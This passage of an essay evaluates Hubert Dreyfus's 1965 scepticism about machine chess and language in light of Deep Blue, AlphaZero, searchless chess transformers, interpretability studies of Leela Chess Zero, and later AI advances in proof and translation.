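Programs also did better against human players. Slate and Atkin's program passed 2000, an expert's rating, in the late 1970s, and Belle earned a master's rating of about 2250 in 1983. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. By 1989, two machines from Carnegie Mellon University, Hitech and Deep Thought, had each beaten a respected grandmaster. Programs improved because computers got faster and programmers removed bugs and refined the evaluation functions, without adding anything like fringe consciousness.

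### Deep Blue

IBM hired members of the Deep Thought team and built Deep Blue, a computer with 480 chips designed only for chess. It could examine about 200 million positions a second. Mac Hack managed about 29 a second when it considered 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes. By Greenblatt's factor of six per half-move, the extra speed alone would let Deep Blue search nearly nine half-moves deeper.

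Deep Blue searched more deeply where one side had few reasonable replies, as a human player does when calculating a series of checks. Its evaluation function scored positions on thousands of features, including the safety of the King and the structure of the pawns. Much of this came from human players. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat Deep Blue in February 1996. IBM then spent fifteen months redesigning the hardware, doubling its calculating power and having grandmasters coach the team, as *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) reports. Three months before the rematch, the programmers found a bug that added an extra Queen to some of the positions in the computer's search.

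Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by two games to one, with three draws. Weber (1997), in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, reports that Kasparov resigned the last game after only 19 moves and said, "I lost my fighting spirit." Six games, including one in which Kasparov collapsed, are not enough to show that Deep Blue was the stronger player, but it could compete with the world champion. On Dreyfus's account, a search program should have stalled long before reaching that level.

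Dreyfus had argued that because the whole tree cannot be searched, chess requires a person's "global awareness" of the board. The weak step in this argument is his claim that we cannot follow the branches "even far enough to form a reliable judgment" about which ones deserve more attention. Whether that is true depends on how far a computer can search and how far it needs to. It was probably true of every computer Dreyfus had seen, but he treated it as a permanent feature of chess. Deep Blue searched far enough for its evaluation function to be reliable most of the time, which was good enough against a human opponent.

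Dreyfus could answer that grandmasters had supplied the global awareness when they helped tune the evaluation function. This is partly right, because a program that counted only material would have played much worse. But Deep Blue applied their advice as explicit features with numerical weights. Dreyfus had doubted that this kind of specific chess knowledge would be enough, but it was enough when combined with a deep search.

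### Did Dreyfus move the goalposts?

The day after the match, Dreyfus appeared on live television with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a long-standing opponent. Dennett said it was time for the sceptics "to start moving the goal posts". He said Dreyfus had been sure thirty years earlier that no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus read out his sentence about the ten-year-old and complained that people had been repeating the story for 35 years. He replied, "I said from the beginning it's a formal game", and so of course a computer could in principle play at world champion level.

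Martin and Williams compare both claims with the 1965 paper. They find no statement that computers would never play good chess, so Dennett was wrong. They also find support for Dreyfus's reply, because he had written that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. But a table in the same paper lists chess among the "uncomputable games", and Martin and Williams point out that he meant uncomputable in practice.

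Dreyfus's television defence is therefore accurate but incomplete. He defended only his earlier statement that a machine could, in principle, work through the entire tree of possible moves. Deep Blue came nowhere near doing that, and it won by a method he had expected to fail in practice.

### Seven hundred thousand games

To explain what Dreyfus missed, Martin and Williams reconstruct his argument as a list of options. A computer could play chess by tracing the whole tree, by using a mathematical shortcut, or by combining a selective search with heuristics. Their example of a shortcut comes from nim, a game in which players take matchsticks from rows. In 1951 a computer called Nimrod played it perfectly without looking ahead, using a short calculation based on the number of matchsticks in each row. Chess has no known shortcut like this, the whole tree is too large, and Dreyfus thought heuristics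 could not capture what experts know.

Deep Blue could also use a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. If the position on the board had occurred in one of those games, the computer looked up which moves the players had chosen, how often, how strong the players were and how the games had ended. It then gave a bonus to the moves with the best record, and sometimes played one without searching. This let it use the skill of experts without anyone having to turn that skill into rules.

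This is a good reply to Dreyfus's claim about rules, but it explains little of Deep Blue's strength. A stored game helps only when the same position comes up again. Because the tree grows so fast, most games leave known positions after the opening, so Deep Blue had to find its moves by searching for most of a game. The designers used the database mainly in the opening, to guide play once Deep Blue had left a smaller book of openings that grandmasters had prepared by hand. Murray Campbell, one of the designers, wrote in the subtitle of a 1999 paper about the database that human experience can "direct a search".

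The idea of a machine that used recorded human play was also older than Martin and Williams suggest. The chess master Larry Kaufman compiled an opening book of perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 moves for Mac Hack, and Greenblatt says games usually stayed in it for six or seven moves. Even Dreyfus had come across the idea, because he quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who said in 1959 that machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Dreyfus mocked this as mythology, and he was probably right about the programs of 1959.

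The list omits the option that mattered more, which is to search every move to a limited depth and then score the positions reached. Martin and Williams describe this method when they discuss Claude Shannon, who called it Type A and expected it to be slow and weak. They place Deep Blue closer to Shannon's other type, which searches only selected moves, but most of Deep Blue's power came from searching broadly before it followed some lines further. Dreyfus also knew about limited search, and he expected it to work for checkers.

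### People and machines together

Kasparov later tried something close to the formidable partnership Dreyfus had imagined in 1965, in which a person zeroes in and a machine counts out. In 1998 he played a match against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer, and they drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. Six games are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the computers had taken over part of the work at which Kasparov was better than Topalov.

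In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. If the human partner's job were only to zero in on promising moves, the grandmasters should have had a clear advantage. The amateurs were better at running their programs, comparing their suggestions and deciding which positions needed a longer search. Teams like theirs were formidable for some years, as Dreyfus had expected. Chess programs have since become so strong that even a grandmaster can seldom improve on their moves, and a partner who overrules the program is more likely to make its play worse.

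## What neural networks that learned chess show

In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a chess program that had learned entirely from its own games. It started with the rules but had no opening book, no grandmaster games and no advice about what makes a position good (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). An earlier version had mastered go, which Dreyfus had put in the same class as chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, explains that nobody had found successful heuristics for go, so programs had to acquire their knowledge of the game by learning.

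AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move and a value estimate, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training begins with random numbers in the network, so the first games are nonsense. For each move in a training game, the program runs 800 simulations, which are short imagined continuations from the current position. After the game, training adjusts the network to bring the value estimate closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to the share of simulations that began with each move.

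The second adjustment turns counting out into something like zeroing in. The network learns to suggest immediately the moves that the search found slowly in earlier games, much as Chase and Simon thought human players do. The better suggestions then improve the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. AlphaZero trained on thousands of specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, the leading search program, after four hours and finished training after nine hours and 44 million games.

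### How the search chooses a move to examine

In each position that a simulation passes through, AlphaZero gives every legal move a score and follows the move with the highest one. The rule comes from the go program:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, and P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of simulations that have continued from this position, and n is the number of those that tried this move. The constant c sets the weight of the second term.

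Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. A sacrifice has a probability of 0.40 and has averaged 0.10 over 19 tries. A quiet move has a probability of 0.04 and has averaged 0.20 over four tries.

Sacrifice: 0.10 + 0.40 × 10 / 20 = 0.30

Quiet move: 0.20 + 0.04 × 10 / 5 = 0.28

The program examines the sacrifice next, although the quiet move has done better and has had fewer tries. Each try shrinks the sacrifice's bonus, so if the sacrifice keeps averaging 0.10, the quiet move overtakes it after three more tries. Unlike the heuristics that Dreyfus criticised, this rule never excludes a move for good, because a neglected move's bonus grows as N grows. It still spends very little time on moves that look bad.

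AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish at a minute a move. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. This probably held it back, but is unlikely to explain why it didn't win a game.

The next table compares how many positions each player examines. The figures for one move assume a minute for AlphaZero and Stockfish, three minutes for Deep Blue, and the fifteen minutes that Mac Hack took in Dreyfus's example.

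| Player | Positions per second | Positions for one move |
|---|---|---|
| Human player | – | about 100, at most 200 |
| Mac Hack | 29 | 26,000 |
| AlphaZero | 80,000 | 4.8 million |
| Stockfish | 70 million | 4.2 billion |
| Deep Blue | 200 million | 36 billion |

Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". It is more human-like than Stockfish's, but AlphaZero still examined at least 24,000 times as many positions as a person does.

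### Playing without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a later DeepMind team, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), removed the search altogether. They took ten million games played by people on the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move once and plays the best, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

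In blitz games against people on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, though blitz suits it because human opponents have little time to calculate. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Memory cannot explain this, because fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and that programs take more advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes. The network also receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. When several moves all win easily, it gives them the same score and may switch between plans until it no longer has a winning position.

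To prevent this wandering, the team let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five seemed almost certain to win. The rating of 2895 therefore reflects a little help from search, and the network had learned to play entirely from Stockfish's searches. The result shows that recognition can be enough to play like a grandmaster, but not that a program could learn to play that well without search.

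Later networks play better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one designed specifically for chess that recognises fortresses, which are defensive positions that the stronger side cannot break down. Fortresses are usually hard to detect by search, because nothing decisive happens within the depth a program can reach.

Even a small search improves play a great deal. Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its policy network alone scored 2292 in a tournament between programs, and searching with 400 simulations per move raised this to 2858. Leela's search is close to the highly selective kind Simon hoped for, but its guidance comes from training, not from rules researchers found in masters' protocols.

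The strongest chess programs still combine search with neural networks. According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), the leading program was Stockfish 17, which uses alpha-beta search and a neural network that helps it evaluate positions.

### Looking inside the network

A network that runs no search program might still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this on Leela's policy network, which processes a position in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a Knight, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a Rook to give checkmate.

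If Leela looks ahead, the square where the Rook will land should matter to its choice of the Knight move. To test this, the researchers replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this to the landing square of the player's second move, the average effect in the tenth layer was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 per cent to 13. Among most other squares, even the most influential would have cut it only to about 37 per cent.

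They also trained a simple classifier to predict the player's second move from Leela's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when trained on a copy of the network with random weights. This is strong evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and they did not test whether Leela compares one line of play with another.

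*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that Leela considers more than one line of play. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting its processing of the squares that mattered to one line often made it switch to the other. Cruz also traced the look-ahead to the seventh half-move, where it was faint, and found that the look-ahead varied greatly with the type of position.

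Leela can also find the right move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would play if processing stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer produced the solution but the final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter move. In one set of puzzles, 57 per cent of these overridden solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of the puzzles Leela solved. The look-ahead was working normally. When the researchers reduced a late layer's weighting of the opponent's threats, Leela recovered 71.7 per cent of the overridden solutions in a separate set.

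Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar error in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. They traced the mistake to features that overrated the defence of one of White's pawns. They also found that the network processes its candidate moves in parallel, through largely separate pathways.

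The network's way of choosing a move doesn't exactly fit either of Dreyfus's categories. From the outside it looks like zeroing in, because the network takes in a position and favours a move without listing alternatives. But its preference depends partly on future moves and replies, which Dreyfus assigns to counting out. It differs from counting out too, because the network handles several lines at once rather than one by one. Dreyfus's division describes what players report quite well, but it is a poor guide to the processes inside this network. Whether it is a better guide to the processes inside a person is still unknown.

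The studies also suggest why a player who unconsciously spots an undefended Rook might then switch to slow calculation. Leela's network has a fixed number of layers, its look-ahead weakens after a few moves, and its bias toward safe play can override a correct solution. Explicit search corrects many of the resulting errors, so a player capable of both has good reason to combine them.

### A different machine or a different program

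Dreyfus deserves some credit for this. He described mastery as recognition gained from experience, and he said in 1965 that progress in game playing required a breakthrough in pattern recognition. He also quoted the researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who complained that programs could not generate their own features and depended on their programmers' ingenuity. Deep Blue still depended on features that people had chosen, whereas AlphaZero learned its own and played better than Stockfish while examining far fewer positions. But Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov twenty years earlier without this breakthrough.

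The case against Dreyfus is that AlphaZero runs on digital chips. He had quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, whose single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". Leela's network fits that description rather well. When Lin and colleagues asked three chess players to rate how consistently its individual units responded to anything recognisable, the average was 2.05 out of 5. But the network is a program that runs on chips doing ordinary arithmetic on explicit numbers. A new kind of program was therefore enough, without the new machine that Dreyfus took Shannon to be describing.

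Dreyfus's defenders can reply that he was only criticising the programs of his day. White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, writes that Dreyfus was tempering hopes of reaching human-like intelligence "through conventional methods". Some of Dreyfus's wording supports this. He says that nobody has "as yet" found the right heuristics, and that machines for informal problems must differ from "present digital computers".

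Readers who think Dreyfus meant any digital program point to the summary of the 1965 paper, where he rejects the belief that a programmer can capture every cognitive performance in a program and simulate it on a digital computer. He also writes in the paper that the digital computer "by definition" lacks a person's tolerance of ambiguity, and that machines able to handle non-formal tasks "could not be digital computers". White also notes that Dreyfus considered one class of problems to be beyond machines in principle. These readers have the better case, because a better program cannot remove a limit that follows from the definition of a digital computer. Dreyfus softened the claim by allowing exceptions for a simulated brain and later for a sufficiently complex neural net, but he did not expect anything practical to come of them.

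By 1992 Hubert Dreyfus had changed his mind about what a computer could run. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted that a computer can simulate a neural network, and saw "no obvious theoretical reason" why networks could not succeed at chess. This was five years before Deep Blue's victory and 25 years before AlphaZero. But they thought the practical problems were immense, and they worried most that a network might learn the wrong lesson from its examples. They recounted what they called a legend about an army network that seemed to recognise tanks hidden among trees but had actually learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

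The brothers thought a network would generalise as people do only if it resembled the human brain and had a similar upbringing. They proposed teaching it a beginner's rules and concepts before giving it experience. AlphaZero did not need to be taught this way. It started from random play and discovered the twelve openings that people play most often. But the brothers' worry about generalisation was reasonable, and Leela's forgotten puzzles are a mild example of what they feared. Safe play is usually a good policy in ordinary games, but Leela also applies it to rare positions where it is wrong.

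### Theorems, translation and reading

Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. Dreyfus looked into a celebrated and supposedly new machine proof about the angles of an isosceles triangle, and found that Pappus had published it in about AD 300. He correctly concluded that the important theorem due by 1967 was "still a long way" off.

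*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge has since used the AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

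Dreyfus had imagined a partnership for problem solving, as he had for chess, in which a person plans the solution and a machine works out the details. Levent Alpöge describes starting this way with Claude, guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Translation is a more serious problem for Dreyfus than chess is, because he put natural language in the non-formal class, which he called "totally intractable" for digital computers. He quoted Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary but had come to think the outlook for high-quality automatic translation was grim. For Oettinger, the main unsolved problem was choosing the right word from context, which language models now do routinely when they translate whole documents. Dreyfus was also sceptical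 about pattern recognition and quoted Oettinger's view that machines would read only very uniform print in the foreseeable future. An ordinary phone can now read a page of almost any book from a photograph.

### How later writers have graded him

Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, wrote in 1993 that some of Dreyfus's comments had proven accurate and perceptive. In 2012, three researchers who study AI forecasts went further in a case study of the 1965 paper. They treated Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider with no particular expertise in AI, found his predictions impressively accurate for their time, and thought he had often been right for the right reasons. The optimism of 1965 faded, good chess programs took much longer than Simon expected, and ambiguity in language proved very hard for computers.

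The three also criticized Dreyfus for taking his predictions to extremes, especially his suggestion that computers might be near the limit of what they could do. By 2012 digital computers could beat anyone at chess and produce understandable translations of most passages.

One critic of this grading objected that Dreyfus's correct predictions are weak evidence of good judgement, because anyone who always predicts failure will look wise when progress is slow. The critic thought it fairer to test whether Dreyfus did better over many predictions than someone who assumed that nothing would happen in the next few years. The objection is too harsh, because Dreyfus expected progress on simple formal problems and gave reasons for drawing the line where he did. But he set no dates, so the critic's test would be hard to run.

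The 2012 graders could not have known about AlphaZero, grandmaster-level chess without search, or today's language models. The language models matter most to their verdict, because the graders singled out Dreyfus's understanding of ambiguity as a case where he was right for the right reasons. He correctly saw that ambiguity would defeat the programs of the 1960s, but his reason was that digital computers cannot tolerate ambiguity, and they now resolve it from context every day.
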